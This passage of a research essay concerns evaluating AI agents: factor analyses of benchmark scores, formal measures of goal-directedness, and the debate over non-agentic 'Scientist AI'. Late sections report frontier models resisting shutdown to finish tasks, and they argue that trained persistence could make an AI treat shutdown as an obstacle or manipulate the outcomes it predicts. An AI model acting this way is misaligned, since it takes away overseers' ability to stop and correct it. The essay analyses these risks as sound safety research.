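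Also, some tasks may not need every layer. If an agent with a browser plans to look up the entry rules for Greece, planning makes up for missing stored knowledge, as in the additive formula, but planning can't do this without a browser. The right formula may therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

### Rating the questions in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with 18 written scales for what a question demands, so they don't have to name factors afterwards. The scales in their method, ADeLe, include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and five kinds of knowledge. A score of 0 means the question makes no such demand, and 5 or more means the demand is very high. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five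 people.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, ADeLe uses only questions that demand nothing else at a higher level. It plots the model's success rate against the level of demand, and the model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on this scale. Adding other models to the study can't change that score, but it can change the factors in a factor analysis. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues contrast two earlier studies of language models, one that found three factors and another that found only one.

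In ADeLe's results for 15 models, knowledge and reasoning depended on different factors. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, and was lower in small models and in those trained to imitate larger ones. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved clearly in models trained to write out a chain of thought, including some with only seven billion weights. In some pairs of models, each model was better than the other at some abilities.

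This is the best evidence from benchmark scores that knowledge and reasoning are separable, and it agrees with the experiments on model weights. But it compares finished models that differ in training data and much else, so it doesn't show the effect of changing only a model's size or only its training.

The ratings also predict success on individual questions. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a predictor trained on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 75% when the questions came from benchmarks not used to train the predictor.

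ADeLe is much less informative about agency. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting decisions along the way. None of the 18 scales concerns persisting toward a goal, though one, volume, records how long a task would take a competent person. A page of ten easy sums rates higher than one easy sum on volume but the same on quantitative reasoning. ADeLe therefore separates a task's length from its difficulty, which METR's time horizon doesn't do.

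### Reasoning and safety as separate dimensions

Benchmark scores can sometimes separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The paper reports that the analysis recovered two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, without using those labels.

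The safety dimension depends mostly on whether a model complies with harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. That is largely a propensity, since a model may be able to write the email and still refuse. Ability also matters, because a model may fail to recognise a disguised request.

Some tests measured something other than what they were meant to. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety, apparently because its questions require a model to keep track of who did what. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and counts ignorance or refusal as safe. Its correlation with reasoning was −0.89, so less capable models tended to score as safer. The four-axis index uses the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP as markers of scientific knowledge.

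Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Safety may not be a single dimension either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), three factors explained the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks better than one or two did. One factor, strictness in refusing, was almost unrelated to a second, which was defined by the benchmarks TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.

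These studies could find a tendency to refuse because their benchmarks scored refusals. Agentic benchmarks usually score only whether the task got done, so analyzing those scores alone can't show whether an agent failed because it gave up or because it lacked the skill.

### Success is not persistence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested how well separate measures of ability predict agentic success. The researchers gave three models quizzes on the knowledge and reasoning needed in eight scientific fields, then ran them as agents on tasks in those fields. In their statistical model, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

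With only three models, it is hard to tell reasoning apart from anything else the best of them did better. The small share attributed to the scaffold also applies only to the two designs tested, both of which kept a running history. On ARC-AGI-3, where one setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning, the choice of scaffold changed scores by tens of points.

In 68% of runs, the records show that the agent gathered evidence but did not use it, which could not be seen from the scores. Agents did this even in fields where they usually succeeded, so a good result did not guarantee a careful process.

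Zhao and colleagues studied behaviour directly by labelling each step in 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models. They adjusted for differences between tasks and scaffolds. Factor analysis of what the agents did, rather than how they wrote, gave two traits. A "planful" model states what it will do next at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before acting. Planfulness correlated with success at 0.38, so it accounts for about 14% of the variation in success between models. Deliberation correlated with success at only 0.06. Success scores would therefore be a poor guide to either trait.

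Persistence is distinct from both announcing plans and being skilled. A model can announce a plan at every step and still drop the task when the plan fails, or it can keep trying without announcing any plan. A skilled model that gives up at the first real obstacle may outscore a more persistent but less skilled one because it runs into fewer obstacles.

Adding a test of persistence to the benchmarks would help, but persistence still might not show up as a separate factor. Developers who train models on long tasks reward both the skill to finish and the tendency to keep going, so both could rise with every new release even if neither depends on the other. To separate them, researchers would need to change one while holding the other fixed, or compare an agent's effort with what it is known to be able to do.

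## What counts as pursuing a goal

Comparing an agent's effort towards a goal with its ability requires a definition of goal pursuit. Existing definitions differ even on whether simple systems pursue goals. Four cases show the differences: a thermostat, a chess program, a mouse looking for cheese, and the language-model agent that books the trip to Athens.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it believes will satisfy its desires. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

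A chess program passes this test easily. A good player can predict that it will take an undefended queen because that helps it win, while hardly anyone could predict the move from the state of its circuits. Similarly, an observer who knows what the traveller asked the Athens agent for can predict that it will look for another flight if the first sells out, without examining billions of weights. Thermostats are a borderline case because "heat the room when it is colder than the dial setting" and "keep the room close to the dial setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

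Any behaviour fits some goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". A goal therefore has to account for the behaviour better than other explanations do.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this a contest between two kinds of description. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, while an agent acts to achieve something. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

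P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on paths through a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The device description was a table that gave a move for each combination of the last move and what lay ahead. The agent description was a goal, one of the balloons, plus some rate of mistakes. Each description spread its probability over all its versions, so neither gained much from being flexible enough to fit anything.

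| Path through the grid | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, partly because it is longer and harder to explain as a set of simple reactions. Under this definition, a less competent system can therefore count as more goal-directed.

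Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who allowed for a change of goal overwhelmingly favoured the agent description, while one who did not favoured the device description almost as strongly. An observer who assumes that goals never change could therefore mistake an agent whose goal has changed for a system that never had one.

### Changing the effects of an action, or the value of its outcome

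A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the flow, but it isn't trying to stop anything. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that Orseau and colleagues' method is too permissive, because it considers only what a system actually does. They propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

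Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time, and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

Setting off to the left gives the mouse only a 30% chance. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two figures swap, and the mouse should set off to the left. The mouse counts as an agent if it switches direction once it has had the opportunity to learn about the new ice.

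Psychologists who study animals use a related test, outcome devaluation, which changes the value of the result instead of the effects of the action. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes how experimenters then pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. The pressing was goal-directed if the rat now presses less, and a habit if it carries on. This inference works only if the rat hasn't pressed the lever for the spoiled food in the meantime, because doing so could have taught it to avoid the lever itself.

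According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this research, behaviour tends to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. A long record of success is therefore poor evidence of goal pursuit, because the practice that produced it may have turned the behaviour into a habit. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a rat plans ahead step by step, because a rat that had only stored a prediction of where each action leads could pass by updating how much it likes the destination.

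The two tests give different results for the thermostat, and the result for a chess program depends on how the program works.

| System | If its actions have new effects | If the outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Someone rewires the heater so that it cools. The thermostat still switches it on in a cold room. | Someone turns the dial down. The thermostat stops heating. |
| Chess program that looks ahead using a file of rules | The file gives knights a new move. The program plays differently. | The file makes checkmate a loss for the player who gives it. The program avoids giving it. |
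| Chess program that is only a trained network | It plays as before until someone retrains it. | It plays as before until someone retrains it. |
| Mouse | It sets off the other way, if it has learned about the ice. | It ignores the cheese, unless going there has become a habit. |
| Athens agent | A notice says that "Book" now only holds a seat for an hour. If it is pursuing the trip, it goes on to confirm the seat. | An email says that the conference is cancelled. If it is pursuing the traveller's purpose, it stops and asks. |

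It is debatable whether the thermostat passes the devaluation test, because the dial may be just another input, like the room temperature. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with its designers is, since the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to new consequences but the finished network usually doesn't. A language-model agent also has fixed weights, but text in its context window can describe a change, so it may adapt during a task.

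In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to devaluation with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one containing a useless key 67% of the time. So the model's tendency to collect keys depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether they were useful. Its tendency to collect useless keys may come from training on text in which keys usually matter. It isn't a habit in the psychologists' sense, because the model hadn't practised collecting keys in this task.

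*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests more directly whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task had two versions that differed only in what success would bring, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. Judges who couldn't see the stakes compared the two pieces of work. The paper reports a mismatch between the outcomes models prefer and how well they perform. This is evidence against treating the stated preferences as goals that drive the work. The models may still have been pursuing a different goal, such as completing whatever task the prompt set, which would make the stakes irrelevant.

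### The maximum-entropy measure

The tests so far mostly sort behaviour into two kinds, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a matter of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse stands between two exits. The cheese is equally likely to be behind either one, and the mouse can tell which. The calculation has four steps.

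First, the observer states the goal as a utility function *U*. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

Next, the observer works out what pursuing this goal would look like at every level of success, from always getting the cheese to always missing it. For each level, the measure uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, meaning the behaviour with maximum entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, the probability of action *d* in situation *s* is:

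P(d | s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s))

The sum runs over all available actions *d*′. The number β sets how strongly the goal affects the choice. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the cheese more reliably.

The observer then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse's choices. If the mouse chooses the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the formula then gives exactly 80%.

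Finally, the observer takes the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual choices, and subtracts the same figure for a random guess. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

score = 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always chooses the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. They use natural logarithms, which turn 1 bit into 0.69.

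Scores from successive decisions add up, so ten such choices can yield up to 10 bits. The total is best read as the amount of evidence for goal pursuit, not the strength of a desire. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 1 bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A chess position with 30 legal moves could yield almost 5 bits, but only if the observer can work out how each move affects the chance of winning, which is far too complex to calculate exactly.

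The choice of outcome matters even more for a language model. Any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so it is pointless to treat a model's own text as the outcome. The observer has to measure something outside the text, such as whether a traveller has a valid booking.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for influencing tomorrow is at least as high as its score for influencing next week. Evidence of a long-term goal should therefore appear early. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't imply a long-term goal, since an agent can work hard on tomorrow's state while being indifferent to next week's.

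### A keen mouse with poor eyesight

Suppose a mouse badly wants the cheese but sees so poorly that it identifies the right exit only 60% of the time. It always goes where it thinks the cheese is. Its score is:

0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 1 = 0.03 bits

A mouse that sees well but hardly cares about cheese, and chooses it 60% of the time, gets the same score. A blind mouse scores 0 no matter how hungry it is. Calculated this way, the measure mixes how much the mouse wants cheese with how well it can find it.

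An observer who knows what the mouse sees can compare each choice with where the cheese appears to be instead of where it is. The short-sighted mouse always acts on what it sees, so pursuit of the cheese now predicts its choices perfectly and its score rises to 1 bit. The indifferent mouse's score stays at 0.03. But this correction requires first finding out how well the mouse can see. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for language models, by testing their abilities before judging how fully they use them.

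### The case against an objective measure

The same short-sighted mouse can score 0.03 bits or 1 bit, depending on which variables the observer chooses. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use problems like this to argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

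One premise is that goals can be described at any level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein in the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All these descriptions predict the same choice when one piece of cheese lies behind one exit, so we can't tell from the choice which is right.

Changing the situation can help distinguish between possible goals. Offering the mouse bread tests whether it only wants to end its hunger, and feeding it beforehand tests whether hunger matters at all. MacDermott and colleagues can also search over many possible goals. In one experiment, they widened an agent's official goal from one square of a grid to four. Its score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The highest score they found for any goal stayed between 32 and 36, because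 the agent kept heading for the nearest goal square and the search found a narrower goal that described this behaviour better.

With these methods, an observer can decide between any two descriptions that predict different behaviour in some situation, but can't reach a single final description, because someone can always add another detail that no test has covered. Rajcic and Søgaard are right about that, but the same is true of many scientific explanations. An observer doesn't need to know every detail of the Athens agent's goal to know whether it will respect the £900 limit.

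Another premise is that an indifferent agent can behave like one pursuing a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about, and an indifferent mouse might do the same. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case in which a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so every route is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach it.

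The maximum-entropy measure gives 0 in both cases if the goal concerns only the outcome, because the mouse can't affect it. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when 0 is also the highest possible score, every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and a score of 0 means that this environment provides no evidence. The remedy is to observe the mouse in an environment where it can affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves call these problems technical and say that they could easily be addressed.

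The premise about interacting agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice race for one piece of cheese, and one turns away from it. The other mouse can't tell whether its rival has lost the scent or is bluffing. Its best move depends on the rival's strategy, which depends on its own. Standard methods for working out such strategies need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This matters for language-model agents, which deal with users, websites and other agents.

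An experimenter can avoid the circularity by giving the second mouse a fixed strategy and treating it as part of the maze. The score is then well defined but applies only to that opponent, and it may miss the ability to respond to a changing one. Kenton and colleagues' method handles some systems with several agents, though it wrongly treats a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. A quantity can exist even if nobody can calculate it exactly, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. Their premise limits where the measure is useful but doesn't make the result subjective.

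Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activations of their grid-world model. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal square, as well as plans several moves long, and the model's actions broadly matched the map. This shows that goal-related information can be recovered from at least one model while it works. It doesn't show that the model wants to reach the square, since an indifferent system could also represent where the square is.

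Together, the objections show that a score depends on the stated goal, the set of variables and the environment. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that any judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, which includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view would make agency a feature of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

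A score can be relative to a frame without being subjective. A passenger's speed is 0 relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Likewise, two observers who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will calculate the same score for the mouse. One of the mouse's two scores measures whether it reliably gets the cheese, and the other measures whether it acts on what it sees.

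The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have yet to define their frames mathematically and leave open how to choose between them. An observer can therefore raise or lower a score by choosing a convenient frame, and saying that one model is "more goal-directed" than another means little without naming the frame. The best protection is to fix the goal and the variables before the test and publish them with the result. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this, since they are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

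### What behaviour leaves undecided

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an observer who sees the agent's choices and their results but not its internal model of the world.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and aims to make as many patients healthy as possible. It knows exactly how well each treatment works on ordinary patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that make the same predictions about everything observed in ordinary patients but different predictions about the new ones.

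| Patients | Healthy with treatment A | Healthy with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either internal model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other internal model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for ordinary patients under either model, but for patients on the second drug it will choose B under one model and A under the other. More data from ordinary patients can't show which model applies. Their blood pressure varies with other, unobserved features of their health, so their results don't show what the AI expects when a drug sets the pressure directly.

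Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options in the new environment, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They give exact conditions for both when the change is a known intervention, such as the second drug. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any options. Observing the agent in several environments or knowing more about the new one narrows the possibilities.

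All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. In practice, training may have given the AI a substitute goal, such as improving a test result that usually goes with good health. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the real aim, they again can't use the AI's behaviour to rule out anything it might do in other situations. If they know the two are closely related, they can rule out some possibilities, but fewer than if they knew the AI's goal.

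These limits apply to watching an agent, but an experimenter can also intervene. Suppose the Athens agent has booked a hundred trips in which the cheapest suitable flight was also the cheapest flight of all. Its record is equally consistent with the goal of getting travellers to their events on time and the goal of paying as little as possible. Another hundred such trips would not help distinguish the two goals. The experimenter could do so with one trip on which the cheapest flight lands after the dinner, provided the agent knows the landing time and can work out that it is too late.

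## Whether a system can reason without pursuing goals

If the system that did the Athens agent's reasoning had no goals, an experimenter would have less need to find out what the agent is pursuing. The case for building such a system starts by dividing agency into four parts, all of which an agent needs. The first is goals, such as getting the traveller to the dinner for under £900. The second is implementation capacity, the ability to act, which the browser and the payment card provide. The third is situational awareness, an understanding of the circumstances that matter to the goal. The fourth is planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that serve the goal in those circumstances.

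### Goals from one place, plans from another

People often get these four things from different sources.

| Arrangement | What the client supplies | What the helper supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client | Goal, awareness, action | Planning |
| A doctor examines a patient and prescribes treatment to take at home | Goal, action | Awareness, planning |
| A web designer works to a brief | Goal, awareness of why the site is needed | Planning, action, awareness of technical details |
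| An executor carries out a will | Goal | Awareness, planning, action |

A public company divides goals, planning and knowledge among different parties. As a legal entity, it has the goal of increasing shareholder value, but it can't plan. The board plans for it and gets much of its information from employees.

These examples show that the parts are potentially separable, meaning that an agent could exist in which they are separate. The parts may still be thoroughly mixed in a particular person or trained model.

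The coach and the doctor also have goals of their own, which is why people worry about conflicts of interest. A person can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to break in, so planning for an outcome doesn't require wanting it. But that person probably has some other goal, such as choosing better locks, so the example doesn't show that anyone can plan without wanting anything.

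Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for software in the early 2010s. What Karnofsky called a "tool" calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the user its calculation, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can usually keep the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

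### Scientist AI

The leading companies have concentrated on building agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues object to this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without acting on them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

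In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. Each is a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent but has no affordances. Their plan is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. For someone flying to Athens for a dinner, a Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a flight arrives in time, but it wouldn't book a seat.

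Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train the Predictor, the part of their system that makes predictions. The first step, contextualisation, rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. If a hotel's website says that the conference centre is a ten-minute walk away, the data records that the website made this claim. The Predictor must then give a probability to the separate hypothesis that the walk takes ten minutes. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts. This is meant to teach the Predictor to explain why people write what they do, instead of imitating them and their goals.

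The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and all the data. It can answer a question *X* directly. It can also average over intermediate statements *z* that another component, the Explainer, proposes:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose the question is whether a flight will land on time, and the Explainer suggests that a strike would matter. If the Predictor gives the strike a probability of 20%, and the flight a 10% chance of being on time with a strike and 90% without one, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74%. A direct answer of 90% would be inconsistent with this. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that when a predictor is inconsistent in this way, its answers depend on how someone breaks the question down. Training penalises such inconsistencies, so a well-trained Predictor should give the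 same answer whether it is asked directly or works through the strike.

Finally, training must be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of using a prediction can't influence the training run that produced the Predictor. Developers can't reward the Predictor because its answer pleased a traveller, or choose between two versions by how well each performed in use. They can record what happened as an ordinary observation for a later training run.

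Any action then comes from a scaffold that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, which few Predictors would make by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours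 such Predictors.

These arguments concern the two numbers but do not measure them. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if their errors hardly affected the training loss, and that a goal-pursuing process could in principle be hidden in the weights behind plausible explanations. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

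No published results yet show whether the design works. None of the studies on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports a trained Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. To fund its work, Canada and Germany will provide up to C$300 million, LawZero (2026) announced in September. For now, Scientist AI is a detailed argument that strong reasoning without goals is possible, and nobody knows how well such a system would reason.

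### Choosing what to think about

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI that can't act will be worse at thinking. A system that can choose the most informative data, focus on the parts of an input that matter most, and give more computation to the questions that need it will learn and reason more efficiently than one that follows a fixed procedure. For example, a medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. Neural networks make similar choices when they focus on part of a text or adjust how long they compute.

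Gwern counts all of these as actions. An agent can also refrain from acting when action is unhelpful, so it should always do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when to refrain.

*David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer-terminal tasks. This offers some support for the idea that a model benefits from choosing what to explore, but the comparison can't isolate that benefit because the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

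The reply is that such choices need a target, but the target can be a better answer to the current question. A system can look up strike news before baggage rules because the news is more useful for its answer, without having a preference about whether the traveller reaches Athens. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to search databases and run programs on this basis. If a learned component chooses the searches, its measure of success must be improvement on the Predictor's training objective, not an effect on the world.

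That boundary is hard to maintain, because a system can also reduce its error by changing the outcome it is predicting. If a system could buy tickets and its training rewarded correct predictions about which flights would sell out, it could learn to buy the last seats itself. Consequence-invariance is meant to remove that incentive. It also limits a Scientist AI when the most useful information would come from an experiment, because the system could design the experiment but would depend on people or separate software to run it.

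Gwern's argument concerns causal separability, because it implies that taking away a system's choices will damage its reasoning. The argument is convincing for a system that makes no choices at all, but it doesn't show that reasoning also suffers when a system has no goals beyond answering the question.

### Learning persistence along with skill

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that this ability and wanting are more or less the same. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably say it of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself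 in.

Long real-world tasks bring surprises that no plan can anticipate. A system that changed targets at each surprise would rarely finish, so success requires repeatedly returning to the same target. Soares adds that this target need not be the one that developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. An AI that had become good at overcoming obstacles in general might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

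If wanting an outcome means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, then by definition any system that succeeds at hard, long tasks wants something. Soares calls this point almost tautological. It doesn't settle which part of the system does the wanting. Suppose a scaffold asks a model every morning how best to get a traveller to Athens, given the latest news, and then carries out the answer. The whole system will work around strikes and sold-out flights. But the model might answer just as well if the scaffold asked how to keep the traveller in London. In that case the model's skill at overcoming obstacles serves whatever goal is in the question, so putting a different goal in the question would change what the whole system wants.

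The more substantial claim is that training on long tasks rewards persistence as well as skill, and that a model might carry that persistence into situations where nobody asked for it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which some frontier models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. This is what one would expect if Soares's argument is right, but the models could also have learned this behaviour by imitating human text.

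Test scores are less helpful. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that long tasks depend on, and tests them with simple exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Like other correlations between test scores, this is evidence that reasoning and goal pursuit are not separable in the pattern of scores, but it does not show whether they are causally separable.

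Persistence can also be strong in one domain and absent outside it. A chess program works around its opponent's defences, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping the board over. A critical review published with Soares's essay argues that an AI could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. This would make the AI's wants safer, but it would still have them.

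Scientist AI avoids the problem by excluding rewards for real-world outcomes, but this also rules out a kind of training that directly rewards success at long tasks. Researchers could directly test the link Soares draws between skill and wanting by training a model only to predict, then measuring how well it plans a week of work. If its plans were as good as those of models trained on outcomes, the link would look much weaker, at least for the model itself.

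### Putting a non-agent in a loop

Someone can turn a network that only rates chess moves into a chess player, without changing the network, by programming a computer to play the highest-rated move. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the same applies to Scientist AI. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed back what happened and ask again.

Competitive businesses have a reason to let an AI tool act on its own. If a human check takes half of a process's time, making the rest infinitely fast only doubles the speed, so Gwern expects pressure to remove the human. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, a traveller wants to get to Athens more than to have a list of flights. The tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan using all available resources, one of those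 resources is the AI itself.

A loop can turn a non-agent into an agent only if the non-agent already supplies the reasoning. This is what defenders of separability claim, so the loop can't be used as an argument against them. The loop is also a separate engineering component that a developer can read, limit or remove.

The argument counts far more against the hope that leaving out agency will make AI safe. A non-agentic model does not stop people who want an agent from building one, and Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take security measures and law as well as technical guardrails. Their 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agents built around it to other work.

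### A theorem prover that searches for days

Suppose a theorem prover receives a set of axioms and a conjecture. At each step, a neural network picks the most promising partial proof and adds a line, and a separate program checks that the line follows. After three days and thousands of failed attempts, the prover finds a thirty-line proof.

Gwern is right that such a system has to choose what to think about. With 20 possible lines at each step, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, sequences of 30 lines. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 10²² years.

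The prover also wants something in Soares's sense, since it returns to the same conjecture after every dead end. But that persistence comes from a few lines of code that repeat the search until it finds a proof or runs out of time. The network would rate partial proofs equally well without those lines, and the loop would keep searching even with a useless network, though it would find nothing. In this system, skill and persistence can each be removed without affecting the other because the designers built them as separate parts.

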